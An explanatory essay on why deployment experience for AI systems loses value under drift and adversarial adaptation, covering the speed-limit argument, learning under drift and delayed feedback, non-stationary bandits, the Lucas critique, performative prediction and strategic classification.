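# How changing and adversarial environments make AI deployment experience lose its value

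## The speed-limit argument and the problem of outdated experience

Developers improve an AI system before release by training it on data they already have, and after release by watching what happens when people use it. The data and lessons from use are the system's deployment experience. A bank's fraud detector improves as the bank finds out which alarms were false, and a self-driving car improves as test drives turn up situations that no engineer had thought of. Where mistakes injure people or cost a lot of money, developers often can't make a product reliable without deployment experience, which comes slowly. It can also go out of date. Fraudsters drop a trick once banks start catching it, and what the detector learned about that trick is then worth very little.

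Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that the external world puts a speed limit on AI innovation. By this they mean that conditions outside the system limit how fast developers can improve AI, or people can adopt it, in a given domain. Their well-known argument addresses how slowly deployment experience accumulates, but not how it goes out of date. Whether the speed limit is permanent or a delay that developers face only once depends a good deal on how long the lessons from deployment stay true.

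### How the argument runs

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor split technological progress into stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns methods into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process by which use spreads. They find speed limits at every stage, so rapid invention need not change the economy quickly. The limit on innovation is the one that involves deployment experience.

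They explain it by contrasting AlphaZero, a game-playing program, with self-driving cars. AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours, given little more than a description of the game and enough computing power. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better technology let the cars drive in more realistic conditions, the driving produced better data, and the data led to better technology, but this took over two decades. Only computing power limited AlphaZero, because losing a chess game against itself harmed nobody, whereas safety limited how much bigger each round of road testing could be than the one before.

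Narayanan and Kapoor think the same thing happens in a milder form with AI agents that book travel or handle customer service. Their errors do far less harm than car crashes, but still enough that nobody wants an agent to learn by making thousands of them. To discover something no human yet knows, AI will probably need experiments on people or organisations, from drug trials to economic policy, and societies will not let developers scale these up at will. Narayanan and Kapoor add that much knowledge inside organisations is unwritten, so the loop may have to run separately in each sector or even each firm, and that privacy concerns limit how much of what each one learns can be shared.

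Narayanan made the claim more precise in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a later conversation with the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. He said engineers won't always have to write code for every unusual case, because systems can learn those cases, but the learning will often have to happen "within real organizations doing real tasks". He said that strong transfer from games to open-ended tasks, or convincing simulations, would count against the thesis. In his slides for a World Bank talk, he summarized the idea as "Now AI needs to learn by doing."

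The passages on speed limits rest mainly on the cost of errors and experiments. Narayanan and Kapoor never argue in the essay that experience becomes outdated, though two passages come close. In one, they expect the goalpost of artificial general intelligence (a system able to do all economically valuable work) to keep moving, because automation changes which tasks are valuable. That claim is about the value of tasks, and old lessons about a task could stay true even as the task became less valuable. In the other, they praise defences against phishing, such as email filters and browser warnings, which have "evolved over decades" and whose basic approach they think remains sound against AI-written attacks. If anything, this suggests that experience against an adversary accumulates. Their main example of a failed deployment isn't about change either. A tool for predicting sepsis missed two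 thirds of cases in hospitals because, among other things, its developers had trained it on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which isn't known when the prediction is needed.

Both men have discussed changing environments elsewhere. Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, a critique that Narayanan co-wrote, list shifts in the data and strategic behaviour among seven flaws of systems that make decisions about people by predicting their future. But their conclusion there concerns whether such systems are legitimate. The step from "people react to the system" to "so part of the slow, costly learning must happen again" is a separate argument, and it would be wrong to credit them with it. (Critics dispute the original argument, and its authors have since restated it, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, as a claim that better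 technical design cannot remove limits external to AI systems.)

### What the argument leaves open

If the lessons last, later self-driving cars benefit from what developers learned over the two decades the technology took. In that case, the speed limit delayed the technology but is now mostly in the past. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes self-driving cars as already safer than humans, which suggests that much of what developers learned on the road has kept its value.

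Suppose a team learns an amount *L* each year, and a fixed share *δ* of its stock of useful lessons expires each year. If *δ* is zero, the stock grows for as long as the team keeps working. Otherwise it levels off at *L*/*δ*, where each year's learning only replaces the lessons that expired. A team that loses a tenth of its stock every year ends up with ten years' worth of learning, and a team that loses half ends up with two years' worth.

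By the same formula, a team that learns twice as fast levels off twice as high, so learning is still worthwhile even when lessons expire. The outcome depends on how fast a system's developers learn and how fast changes in the world make their lessons false, and the 2025 essay gives neither rate. Real domains also mix lessons that last with lessons that expire quickly. Wet roads will still lengthen braking distances in thirty years, while the wording of this month's scam messages may be out of date by next month.

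### Three kinds of change

An environment is nonstationary when the relation between a system's inputs and the right answers changes over time. The drift rate is how fast that relation changes, and the cause of the change matters as much as its speed.

Outside change is change that would have happened without the system. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a synthesis of research on predictions that alter what they predict, gives the example of an ageing population. People grow older whether or not hospitals use a model to make predictions about them.

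Induced change is caused by deploying the system. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) mentions disease forecasts, which guide interventions that slow the disease's spread. The forecast alters the epidemic even though nobody is trying to deceive anyone.

Adversarial adaptation is induced change made by people who gain when the system errs. In an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *AI Snake Oil*, Kapoor described how members of online communities that discuss eating disorders found slang that got round moderation when social media platforms clamped down on these discussions. A filter trained on the old vocabulary can still recognise those words but miss the people it was meant to catch, because they have stopped using them.

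The border between the last two kinds is blurry. Wang and colleagues discuss a proposal to allocate donor kidneys by how long each patient would live after a transplant. Such a score would give patients a reason to neglect their kidneys, since those whose kidneys failed younger would be more likely to get a transplant. Those patients would be responding to the score for their own benefit, and they could undermine the system's purpose even if it predicted their survival correctly.

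Some changes leave old lessons true. *When Predictions Shape Reality* distinguishes concept shift, in which the relation between a case's features and its outcome changes, from covariate shift, in which only the mix of cases changes. If older patients were always at higher risk and a hospital now sees more of them, what a model learned about older patients still holds, and the only problem is that it may have seen too few. Concept shift is more damaging to deployment experience because more data from before the shift won't help.

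### Feedback delay and retraining

The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on newer data. How well this works depends on the feedback delay, the time between a decision and learning whether it was right. One system that Wang and colleagues examine is COMPAS, which US courts use to assess defendants before trial and which predicts, among other outcomes, re-arrest within two years. Nobody can record that a defendant went two years without re-arrest until the two years are over, so even with nightly retraining, the newest complete records would describe decisions from two years earlier.

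Retraining poses a further problem when deployment itself causes the change. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, describes a loop in which developers fit a model to the data, deployment shifts the data, and they retrain, but soon face the same problem again. Throughout this loop, the model in use is no longer the best one. *Performative Drift Resistant Classification Using Generative Domain Adversarial Networks* (2025) adds that retraining is not always sustainable, because each update is likely to cause a new kind of drift.

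### Three meanings of "permanent"

People who call a speed limit permanent may mean any of three things. They may mean that in every period, someone must work to keep the system current and tolerate some error. They may mean that the system always lags behind the environment. Or they may mean that the technology never gets past a certain level of performance or adoption. Inferring the third from the first is an easy mistake to make.

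Tax software must be updated every year, but there is hardly any lag where governments publish the new rates before they take effect, because the update can be ready on the day. Spam filters also need continual updates because spammers keep changing their messages, but this has not limited their adoption. In the interview with Hendrix, Kapoor put them among the AI that works well on social media, since the sites would be useless without them. AI can also face a limit when its data has not gone out of date. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting elections, because the events are unavoidably random.

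A detector can improve even if its lag never closes. Suppose it misses 5% of cases when its lessons are fresh and one more percentage point for each month of their age. With a three-month feedback delay and monthly retraining, its lessons are always three to four months old, so it misses 8 to 9%. A better method that missed only 2% when fresh would cut the total to 5 to 6% with the same lag, and a detector built on signs that are hard for opponents to change would lose less than a point a month. The lag sets a ceiling on performance only if nobody can improve any of these quantities further. Even then, it limits adoption only if the people deciding whether to use the detector consider 8% too many misses, which will depend on what they would use instead.

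Change also does not always keep adding error. Lee and Zrnic model the data at any moment as a blend of two parts, one that responds to the deployed model and one that drifts for outside reasons. They prove that when there is no outside drift and the response to the model is mild enough, repeated retraining keeps the total excess error below a fixed bound however long the process runs. With outside drift, the bound grows with the total distance the target has moved. They measure excess error against a stable model, meaning one that best fits the data its own deployment produces, and a stable model may still perform poorly. They also assume that the responsive part reacts to the same model in the same way every time, so an opponent who keeps inventing new tricks belongs with the drift.

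Theory of this kind can show which losses follow from which assumptions, but not how fast payment fraud changes. Experiments in which people gain by beating a system can isolate how they adapt, though usually with smaller stakes and over shorter periods than in real life. Researchers can measure how quickly a model decays by training it on old data and testing it on newer data, but the people in those data were reacting to whatever system was running at the time, not to the model being tested. Records from payment fraud, content moderation, financial markets and road traffic involve real stakes, but they mix the effects of outside change, adversaries and the operator's own spending. Comparisons with human experts matter because their experience also goes out of date, and this holds AI back relative to people only if AI loses more by it or relearns more slowly. The remaining questions have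 to be addressed by argument, above all whether much faster AI could relearn as quickly as the world changes.

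## Theory of learning while the world drifts

An expired lesson can do harm, although the formula *L*/*δ* counts it as merely useless. A model trained on old cases learns answers that are no longer right. Discarding those cases can also cause errors, because a model trained on only a few cases will fit chance features of the sample as well as real patterns. Statistical learning theory, which studies how accurately anyone can learn from a given amount of data, expresses this tradeoff as a formula. It can be used to calculate how much error steady drift makes unavoidable and how much a feedback delay adds.

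### The best training window

Suppose a developer trains a model on the latest *r* labelled examples, which are past cases with their right answers. The model's error here is roughly how much worse it does today than the best model of the same type would do. *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift* (Mazzetto and Upfal, 2023) divides this error into sampling error and drift error.

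Sampling error comes from having a limited number of examples, *r*. It is at most about √(*d*/*r*), where *d* is the VC dimension, a measure of how complex the type of model is. The VC dimension is the largest number of cases for which models of that type can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers. For example, a bank's fraud rule might flag every payment above some cutoff. The bank can choose a cutoff that flags a single payment or one that doesn't, but with two payments, no cutoff flags only the smaller one, so *d* is 1.

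Drift error comes from the age of the examples. If the relation between cases and right answers moves by at most *D* from one example to the next, the oldest of *r* examples is out of date by up to about *rD*. Together:

error ≤ about √(*d*/*r*) + *rD*

A longer window shrinks the first term and enlarges the second. Setting the derivative with respect to *r* to zero gives the best window, *r* = (*d*/4*D*²)^(1/3). Substituting this into the sum gives an error of 3(*dD*/4)^(1/3), or about 1.9(*dD*)^(1/3). Theorists usually drop the constant and write the error as order (*dD*)^(1/3).

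Suppose the bank uses the cutoff rule, with *d* = 1, and receives 1,000 labelled payments a day. If the right answer changes for one payment in a thousand each day, the drift is 0.001 a day, or one millionth per example. The best window is then about 6,300 examples, or just over six days of data, and the error bound is about 0.019, or about two extra mistakes per hundred payments.

| Training window | Sampling error | Drift error | Total |
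|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day (1,000 examples) | 0.032 | 0.001 | 0.033 |
| 6.3 days (6,300 examples) | 0.013 | 0.006 | 0.019 |
| 30 days (30,000 examples) | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.036 |
| 100 days (100,000 examples) | 0.003 | 0.100 | 0.103 |

A bank that trained on all hundred days would have an error bound five times as high as that of a bank that kept only the last six. *Time and the Value of Data* (Valavi, 2022) concludes that a firm with a limited but sufficient amount of recent data can build more accurate models than a firm with an endless supply of older data.

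If the bank gets eight times as many labels a day, the drift per example falls to an eighth of what it was, and the error bound halves to about 0.009. But the bank has to keep receiving labels at that rate to maintain the lower bound. If payments start to drift twice as fast, it needs twice as many labels a day to keep the bound the same.

A better method can't avoid this in general. As Mazzetto and Upfal recount, Philip Long showed in 1998 that a learner can achieve an error of order (*dD*)^(1/3), and that rate is the best possible in the worst case. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (Mazzetto, 2024) describes a matching limit for a simpler task, estimating how often each of several outcomes currently occurs. In a fixed world the error goes to zero as examples accumulate, but under steady drift it stops falling once the window reaches its best length.

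The error floor is much lower when the labels contain no mistakes and some model of the chosen type is exactly right. Sampling error then falls roughly as *d*/*r*, so a learner can use a shorter window. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) gives an error of about √(*dD*) for this case, apart from a logarithmic factor. With the numbers above, minimising *d*/*r* + *rD* gives an error of about 0.002 from a window of a single day. The paper also cites proofs that no method can do fundamentally better for some common types of model, so some error remains even with perfect labels.

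### What feedback delay adds

So far we have assumed that the bank learns at once whether each payment was fraudulent, but it may have to wait for customers to notice and complain. If labels arrive 30 days late, the training window moves back by 30 days. At a drift of 0.001 a day, this can add as much as 0.03 to the error, for a total of about 0.049.

Eight times as many labels would reduce the total error from 0.049 to 0.039, and even an unlimited supply would leave the 0.03 caused by delay. The bank in this example would gain more by getting its labels two weeks sooner than by getting eight times as many. If the labels were perfect, delay would account for nearly all of the error.

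*Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (Csaba, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured how delayed labels affect accuracy on streams of images whose content changes over time. At each step, a model classified a new batch of images and received their labels 0, 10, 50 or 100 steps later. On one stream, where the model had to guess where photographs were taken, accuracy was 20.2% without delay and 11.7% with a delay of 100 steps. Extra computing power recovered only part of the lost accuracy.

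Accuracy fell with longer delays on all four datasets tested, but not in the straight line that the simple formula suggests. The first ten steps of delay caused about half of the total drop in accuracy on the location task and most of it on a landmark-recognition task. One reason may be that images of the same category tend to arrive in bursts. A model with immediate labels can do well by guessing that the next image is in the same category as the last few, but even a short delay removes this shortcut.

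Csaba and colleagues also tried to make up for the missing labels by using the newest images before anyone had labelled them. Their method retrained the model on the old labelled images that most resembled the new ones. It recovered 87 to 100% of the loss on the landmark task, 16 to 33% on the location task and almost nothing on a set of yearbook portraits, where the styles themselves had changed. A developer can use unlabelled data to see which cases are now common, but not to see directly whether the right answer for a given case has changed.

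### When the cost fades and when it recurs

The window formula assumes that drift continues at the same rate. *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2013) allows change to come in any pattern and limits only its total. In its setting, a decision-maker picks an option in each of *T* rounds and incurs a loss that depends on the option and the round. The variation budget *V* caps the total change, which is the sum, over each pair of consecutive rounds, of the largest change in any option's expected loss.

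Dynamic regret measures performance as the total extra loss compared with an oracle that knows the best option in every round. For a broad class of problems, the best achievable worst-case regret over *T* rounds with total change *V* is of order *V*^(1/3) *T*^(2/3). The average extra loss per round is therefore of order (*V*/*T*)^(1/3), the cube root of the average drift per round, as in the window formula.

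If the costs change by a total of 1 and then stop changing, the average extra cost is about 0.1 per round over a thousand rounds and about 0.01 over a million (ignoring constants). If they change by 0.001 in every round, the total change *V* grows in proportion to the number of rounds *T*, and the average stays at about 0.1 however long the decision-maker continues. Besbes and colleagues prove more generally that some methods have an average extra cost that goes to zero when total change grows more slowly than time, but that no method can guarantee this when total change grows in proportion to time.

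This gives a formal test of whether a domain imposes a loss once or in every period. But even when change stops, the total extra loss keeps growing, as *T*^(2/3), so a "one-time" loss means one whose average per round becomes negligible. That can take a very long time. If *V* grows as the square root of *T*, the average still goes to zero, but after a million rounds it is still about 0.1. And because regret measures the distance from an oracle, a system with constant regret can still improve every year if the oracle's results improve.

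*Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization* (Wan, Yao and colleagues, 2023) applies the same kind of analysis to delayed feedback. An adversary chooses the losses, and the learner finds out about each one only later. The paper proves a regret bound of order √(*qT*(*P* + 1)), where *T* is the number of rounds, *q* is the average delay in rounds and *P* is the total distance that the best decision moves, and shows that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. If the best decision stops moving, the worst-case regret per round goes to zero even when the delay is long. If it keeps moving at a steady pace, the worst-case regret per round never fades, and quadrupling the delay doubles it.

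### Why the learner must keep exploring

Many systems get feedback only on the choices they make. A bank that blocks a payment may never learn whether it was genuine. To check whether its rule is still right, the bank has to let through some payments that the rule would block. A small investor doesn't have this problem, because anyone can look up how a share performed without buying it.

The bank faces what theorists call a bandit problem, named after a gambler who must choose among slot machines and sees only the payout of the machine played. If the average payouts stay fixed, the gambler can experiment less as evidence builds up. *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards* (Besbes, Gur and Zeevi, 2014) shows that when the average payouts of *K* machines change, the best achievable regret is of order (*KV*)^(1/3) *T*^(2/3).

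The proof that no strategy does better divides time into batches of *n* rounds. In each batch one machine, chosen at random, pays slightly more than the others, by *ε*. Identifying that machine takes about 1/*ε*² plays, so if *ε* is about 1/√*n*, the batch is over before the gambler can reliably find it. The gambler therefore loses about 1/√*n* per round. Each new batch uses about *ε* of the variation budget *V*, and there are *T*/*n* batches, so *V* is about *T*/*n*^(3/2). Solving for *n* gives a loss of about (*V*/*T*)^(1/3) per round. Because the better machine is chosen afresh for each batch, what the gambler learned in one batch is no help in the next.

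Besbes and colleagues observe that changing payouts give the gambler a reason to discard old observations, and that having fewer observations is a reason to explore more. *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Non-Stationary Bandit Problems* (2008) proves that the less a strategy explores, the longer it may stay with a bad option after a sudden change.

Exploration remains necessary even when a single observation reveals an option's exact current value. Zhang (2026) studies this noise-free case in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*. The learner can miss an option that was inferior last month and is now the best, because the results of the option in use may not have changed. Zhang proposes checking every plausible option once, using the best for a while, and repeating this cycle for as long as the values keep changing. With ten options and a change of 0.001 per round, the formula gives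 an interval of about 71 rounds, so the learner spends about a seventh of its time checking.

### Predictable change

These limits all concern the worst pattern of change that a given budget allows. Suppose one of a shop's two window displays sells better on weekdays and the other sells better at weekends. The total change grows in proportion to time, so by the variation-budget test the losses might recur forever. But once the owner has noticed the pattern, they no longer have to relearn which display sells better.

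*An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (Min and Russo, 2023) measures this by the entropy rate of the best action. If the statistics of the process don't change over time, the entropy rate is how uncertain someone who knows all the earlier best actions would still be about the next one. If a fair coin toss decided each day which of two displays was better, the entropy rate would be one bit a day. For the weekly pattern it is zero, even though the best display keeps changing.

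Their main theorem is that average regret is at most √(*ΓH*), where *H* is the entropy rate and *Γ* is the squared regret that the learner's method incurs per bit of information it gains about the best action. When *H* is zero, average regret goes to zero, even in a world that never stops changing. This is consistent with Besbes and colleagues' lower limit on regret, which requires changes that the learner cannot foresee. Min and Russo also construct problems with unpredictable changes in which no method does much better than their theorem guarantees.

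Their examples show that an environment can change a great deal without becoming equally unpredictable. In one simulation, modelled on the tests that websites run to compare two versions of a page, shocks to user behaviour made the results extremely volatile but moved both versions up and down together. Which version was better changed only five times in 1,000 periods, and the volatility hardly affected how well the learning methods did. News recommendation is harder because what a site learns about an article's appeal is of no direct use once the article is gone, and in data from Yahoo, an article stayed in the pool of candidates for 17.9 hours on average. Still, the site can use its experience with thousands of earlier articles to estimate how appealing a new one is likely to be, and that knowledge stays useful for much longer.

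Retraining on recent data does not by itself exploit predictable change. A model trained on the past week's sales, without the dates, would recommend display A every day. In *Prospective Learning*, De Silva, Ramesh and colleagues (2024) give the learner time as an input, so it produces a sequence of predictors for future dates instead of one for the present. They prove that the learner's error approaches the lowest possible level under certain assumptions about how the data change, and show that standard training without time can fail. *Prospective Learning in Retrospect* (2025) adds that methods which adapt only after the data change often miss simple, predictable changes.

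It is less clear how much this helps against opponents. Min and Russo assume that the learner knows the statistical process by which the world changes and that its actions don't affect that process, which leaves out change the learner itself causes. A fraudster who profits from surprise has a reason to avoid patterns, but may still fall into them out of habit or because they know only a few tricks. When the world changes too fast to follow, Min and Russo suggest aiming for a simpler target, such as keeping a choice until it is clearly worse than the best one. A learner can do nearly as well as such a target if following it takes little new information, and may do better overall than a learner that wastes effort trying to follow every change.

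### Finding the window without knowing the drift rate

The best window depends on *D*, which developers rarely know. Mazzetto and Upfal showed that an algorithm can do without it. Their algorithm starts with the most recent example and keeps doubling the window, each time comparing estimates from the current and doubled windows. It stops when the two differ by more than chance would explain, because the older data must then come from a noticeably different world. Its error is within a constant factor of the best guarantee that any fixed window would give. When there is no drift, it uses at least half of the data and loses almost no accuracy.

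Practitioners often use a related method called ADWIN. As *When to Retrain* (2026) describes it, ADWIN monitors a model's stream of errors and triggers retraining when the error rates in two parts of a recent window differ by more than chance would explain. Its sensitivity depends on tuning. In a synthetic test, one setting produced no false alarms before the drift began, while a slightly stricter one sometimes missed an abrupt change. *The Window Dilemma* (2026) identifies a deeper problem, which is that each example may come from a slightly different distribution, so a developer's estimates of the world "before" and "after" depend on where the developer divides the window.

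Several bandit algorithms also achieve the *V*^(1/3) *T*^(2/3) rate without advance knowledge of *V*, typically by returning to discarded options from time to time, as Nguyen, Gaucher and Vernade (2025) describe in *Non-Stationary Lipschitz Bandits*. But Zhang proves that in the noise-free setting, a single strategy that must cope with any amount of change can do worse than strategies designed for a known amount, by a factor that grows as the fourth root of *T* divided by the number of options. A learner that rarely checks for changes does well if none occur and badly if some do, and there is no way to tell beforehand which will happen.

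These algorithms remove the need to know the drift rate, but they don't remove the error that drift causes or shorten feedback delays. ADWIN requires a record of which predictions were wrong, so if labels arrive a month late, its alarm comes at least a month late.

### From worst cases to real domains

The theory takes the drift rate as given, but real rates vary widely. *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2022) compared how quickly text from different Reddit forums lost its value for predicting conversations there. Text from the history forum kept its value almost indefinitely, while text from other forums lost value faster. The formulas also leave out constants that depend on the problem, so the 0.019 in the example shows how the quantities trade off but is not a forecast for any bank.

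Worst-case results may also be far too pessimistic. A proof that no method can beat a certain rate shows that some pattern of change holds every method to that rate, but fraud or traffic may not follow such a pattern. Nguyen and colleagues point out that if every option improves by the same amount in every round, the total variation grows without limit while the best choice stays the same. Changes can also cancel out. The term *rD* rests on the assumption that each small change takes the world further from where it was, but if an old scam returns, the old examples of it become useful again.

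We can't tell from any finite record whether a loss will keep recurring, because the test depends on what happens over unlimited time. Ten years of steady change in fraud methods would be equally consistent with change that never ends and change that fades out in the eleventh year.

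## Theory of models that change what they predict

The formulas so far assume that the drift rate is the same whatever model a bank deploys. When deployment itself causes drift, the amount depends on the model, and each retrained model can cause more. Economists ran into this problem decades before machine learning researchers did.

### The Lucas critique

By the early 1970s, economists were using statistical models fitted to past data to predict the effects of new policies. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Robert Lucas (1976) argued that these predictions could be badly wrong even if the models forecast well. The models' equations summarise decisions that people made under the old policy. A new policy changes what people expect, so they make different decisions, and the old equations no longer describe them. Economists call this argument the Lucas critique.

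One of Lucas's examples is a tax credit for firms that buy equipment. Earlier estimates of its effect assumed that firms saw every tax change as permanent. But a firm that expects the credit to end next year has a reason to buy now. Lucas calculated that if the credit was typically off for five years and then on for one, switching it on would raise the amount of equipment firms wanted by about 4.5 times as much as the standard method implied, though probably somewhat less after allowing for delays in investment.

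Lucas didn't think this ruined short-term forecasting. Forecasters already refitted their equations and gave old data less weight, which works while people adapt slowly. But they can't learn from refitting what an untried policy will do, and Lucas noted that some policies change behaviour immediately. A fraud team has a similar problem when it changes its detector, because its data show how fraudsters behaved under the old one.

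### Performative prediction

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought this problem into machine learning theory. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. Their main tool is the distribution map, *D*(*θ*), which gives the distribution of cases and outcomes that deploying a model *θ* would produce. (This *D* is unrelated to the drift *D* of the last section.) A model's performative risk is its average loss on *D*(*θ*), the data that its own deployment produces.

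We can adapt one of their examples to a bank with two equally large groups of loan applicants. If the bank predicted a 50% chance of repayment for everyone, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would repay. Applicants with higher predictions get cheaper loans, which are easier to repay. Suppose a group's repayment rate rises by 0.2 percentage points for each point the bank's prediction is above 50%, and falls by 0.2 for each point below.

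The bank starts by predicting a 70% repayment rate for the first group. The cheaper loans raise the rate to 74%, so the bank retrains and predicts 74%. The rate then rises to 74.8%, and to 74.96% after the next retraining. The prediction and the actual rate both approach 75%, where they agree.

The model that predicts 75% for the first group and 25% for the second is performatively stable, meaning that no other model does better on the data this model produces. Retraining would return the same model. The performatively optimal model, which has the lowest performative risk, is a different one here. It predicts 83.3% for the first group, although only 76.7% then repay. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 against 0.188), because the even cheaper loans make repayment more certain and so easier to predict.

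In a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) distinguish learning (fitting a model to current conditions) from steering (pushing the world towards conditions that are easier to predict). Steering can hurt people, as in the example, where the optimal model charges the second group more than the stable model does and fewer of them repay.

A developer can check whether a model is stable using data from its own deployment. Checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how people would respond to every other model, which the developer can observe only by deploying those models. Small pilots may also mislead. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) analyses a worst case in which the people in a sample make the predictions come true while the wider population does the opposite.

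### Why repeated retraining can settle down

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if people respond weakly enough. The condition involves three quantities:

- *ε* is the strength of the response, or how far the data can move when the model changes by one unit.
- *β* measures how much a shift in the data can tilt the loss curve, which shows the loss for each possible model.
- *μ* is the minimum curvature of the loss curve, or how sharply it bends upwards around the best model.

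Suppose two models differ by one unit. Deploying one instead of the other moves the data by at most *ε*, which tilts the loss curve by at most *εβ*. Because the curve has steep sides, this tilt moves its lowest point by at most *εβ*/*μ*. Each round of retraining therefore multiplies the gap between any two starting models by at most *εβ*/*μ*. If this factor is below 1, the gap between the deployed model and the stable one shrinks in every round.

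In the loan example the factor is 0.2, so the gap goes from 5 percentage points to 1, then 0.2, then 0.04. The gaps add up to no more than 6.25 points however long the bank keeps going, so the total loss from this kind of induced change is limited. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable models are close to optimal ones when the response is weak, so the bank loses little by settling for a stable model.

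If the factor is 1 or more, retraining can fail to converge, but it won't necessarily fail. Perdomo and colleagues simulated loan applicants who could adjust three of the ten features in a credit-scoring dataset. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly to the model, but not when they responded strongly. A method that changes the model by one small step per round also converged when responses were weak, even though none of the tested settings met the theorem's condition for that method.

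### Adding change from outside

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the distribution map never changes. In Lee and Zrnic's blend of induced and outside change, the data in round *t* are:

*D*ₜ(*θ*) = (1 − *α*)*D*(*θ*) + *αP*ₜ

*P*ₜ is the part that changes for outside reasons, and *α* is its share of the data, which may vary but is constant here. Because only the rest of the data responds to the deployed model, each round of retraining now multiplies the distance to the current stable model by at most (1 − *α*)*εβ*/*μ*.

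Suppose *εβ*/*μ* is 1.2. If all change is induced, *α* is 0 and the factor is 1.2, so convergence is not guaranteed. If half the data come from people who don't respond to the model, *α* is 0.5 and the factor is 0.6. A model that starts 10 units from the stable one is then at most 6 units away after one round, 3.6 after two and 2.2 after three, if the stable model doesn't move.

Fast outside change can cancel this progress. Suppose it moves the stable model by 4 units every round. Retraining brings the deployed model from 10 units away to within 6, but then the stable model may move 4 units further off, which makes 10 again. With a factor of 0.6, the bound on the distance settles at 2.5 times the movement per round. Lee and Zrnic's bound on regret, measured against the stable model, has the same structure:

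regret ≤ *L*/(1 − *γ*) × (starting distance + total movement of the stable model)

Here *γ* is the contraction factor (0.6 in the example) and *L* limits how much the loss can change per unit of distance. If the stable model keeps moving, the starting distance is the only source of added loss that does not recur.

Retraining twice as often would halve the movement per round, and therefore the lag, but only if labels arrive in time and people finish responding within the shorter round. People's responses can also amplify outside change. When drift changes which model is best, people respond to the new model, and their response changes the best model again. With the numbers above, Lee and Zrnic's limit on how far the stable model can move in a round is 2.5 times what it would be if nobody responded.

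In a test of the theory on simulated credit applicants, regret was higher with a larger share of unresponsive people when that group changed at random in every round. When the group stayed the same, regret was lower with a larger share, because unresponsive people made the data more stable.

### Changing features at a cost

The distribution map describes how people respond but not why. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) derives the response from people's motives. An institution publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, who can then spend money or effort to change their features. They do so only if the change gets them accepted and acceptance is worth more to them than what they spend. The institution wants to judge people by their original features, so it anticipates these changes when choosing its rule. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one side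 commits to a strategy first and the other responds after seeing it. Perdomo and colleagues show that the institution's best choice is the performatively optimal model.

*Strategic Classification* gives the example of a school that predicts a child's success from the number of books in the home, so parents have a reason to buy books that nobody will read. Suppose the school wants children from homes that originally had more than 100 books, a book costs $10, and parents value a place at $1,000. If the school sets the cutoff at 200 books, families who started with more than 100 can reach it for less than $1,000, and buying enough books isn't worth the money for other families. The school then admits exactly the children it wanted and never has to retrain its model.

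But a family with 150 books has to spend $500 on books it doesn't need. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) shows that making a rule more robust to strategic behaviour also widens the gap between the costs that disadvantaged and advantaged groups bear.

The school also has to know what books cost and what a place is worth to parents. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for "separable" costs, a class that includes the price of books. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) calls the assumption that costs are separable "strong and somewhat unrealistic". For costs in general, Hardt and colleagues prove that even getting close to the best rule is NP-hard, so computer scientists expect no method to solve large cases in a feasible time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding even a locally optimal rule is computationally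 hard. These are worst-case results. On data about spam reviews with simulated gaming, Hardt and colleagues' method did better than a standard classifier, even when their estimates of spammers' costs were well off.

Buying unread books is gaming, which means changing one's features without changing the outcome they are supposed to predict. It is real improvement if the parents read with their child instead and the child does better at school as a result. Gaming makes old lessons false, because having many books at home no longer predicts a child's success as well. Those lessons can still hold after real improvement. If reading causes success, the only change is that more of the cases are children who read. A fraudster who splits a large payment into small ones to avoid an alarm is gaming, since the payments are still fraudulent.

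### When the response jumps

The convergence theorems require a smooth response, in which a small change to the model causes only a small change in the data. Perdomo and colleagues give an example without this property. It works like a navigation app that predicts the chance of a jam on a road. If the app predicts less than 50%, everyone takes the road and it jams. If it predicts 50% or more, everyone avoids the road and it stays clear. After a jam, the app retrains and predicts 100%, so the road stays clear. It then retrains and predicts 0%, so the road jams again, and the cycle repeats forever.

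*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) shows that choosing at random among several models avoids this problem. It proves that many common learning methods produce a sequence of models whose random mixture is close to stable, however people respond to the predictions. But a stable mixture can still predict badly. In the navigation example, the app could choose at random between predicting 49% and 51%. The road would then jam half the time, and no fixed prediction would do noticeably better on the resulting data, but drivers would learn almost nothing from the app.

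Real responses are often smoother than theory suggests. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021), in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, show that if everyone knew the rule and responded perfectly, people would either move exactly to the cutoff or not move at all, leaving a gap just below the cutoff and a cluster at it. They point to US credit scores from 2003, which showed no such break at 620, a common cutoff for good loan terms. Yelp restaurant ratings also showed no significant break at the points where the site rounds them to the next half star.

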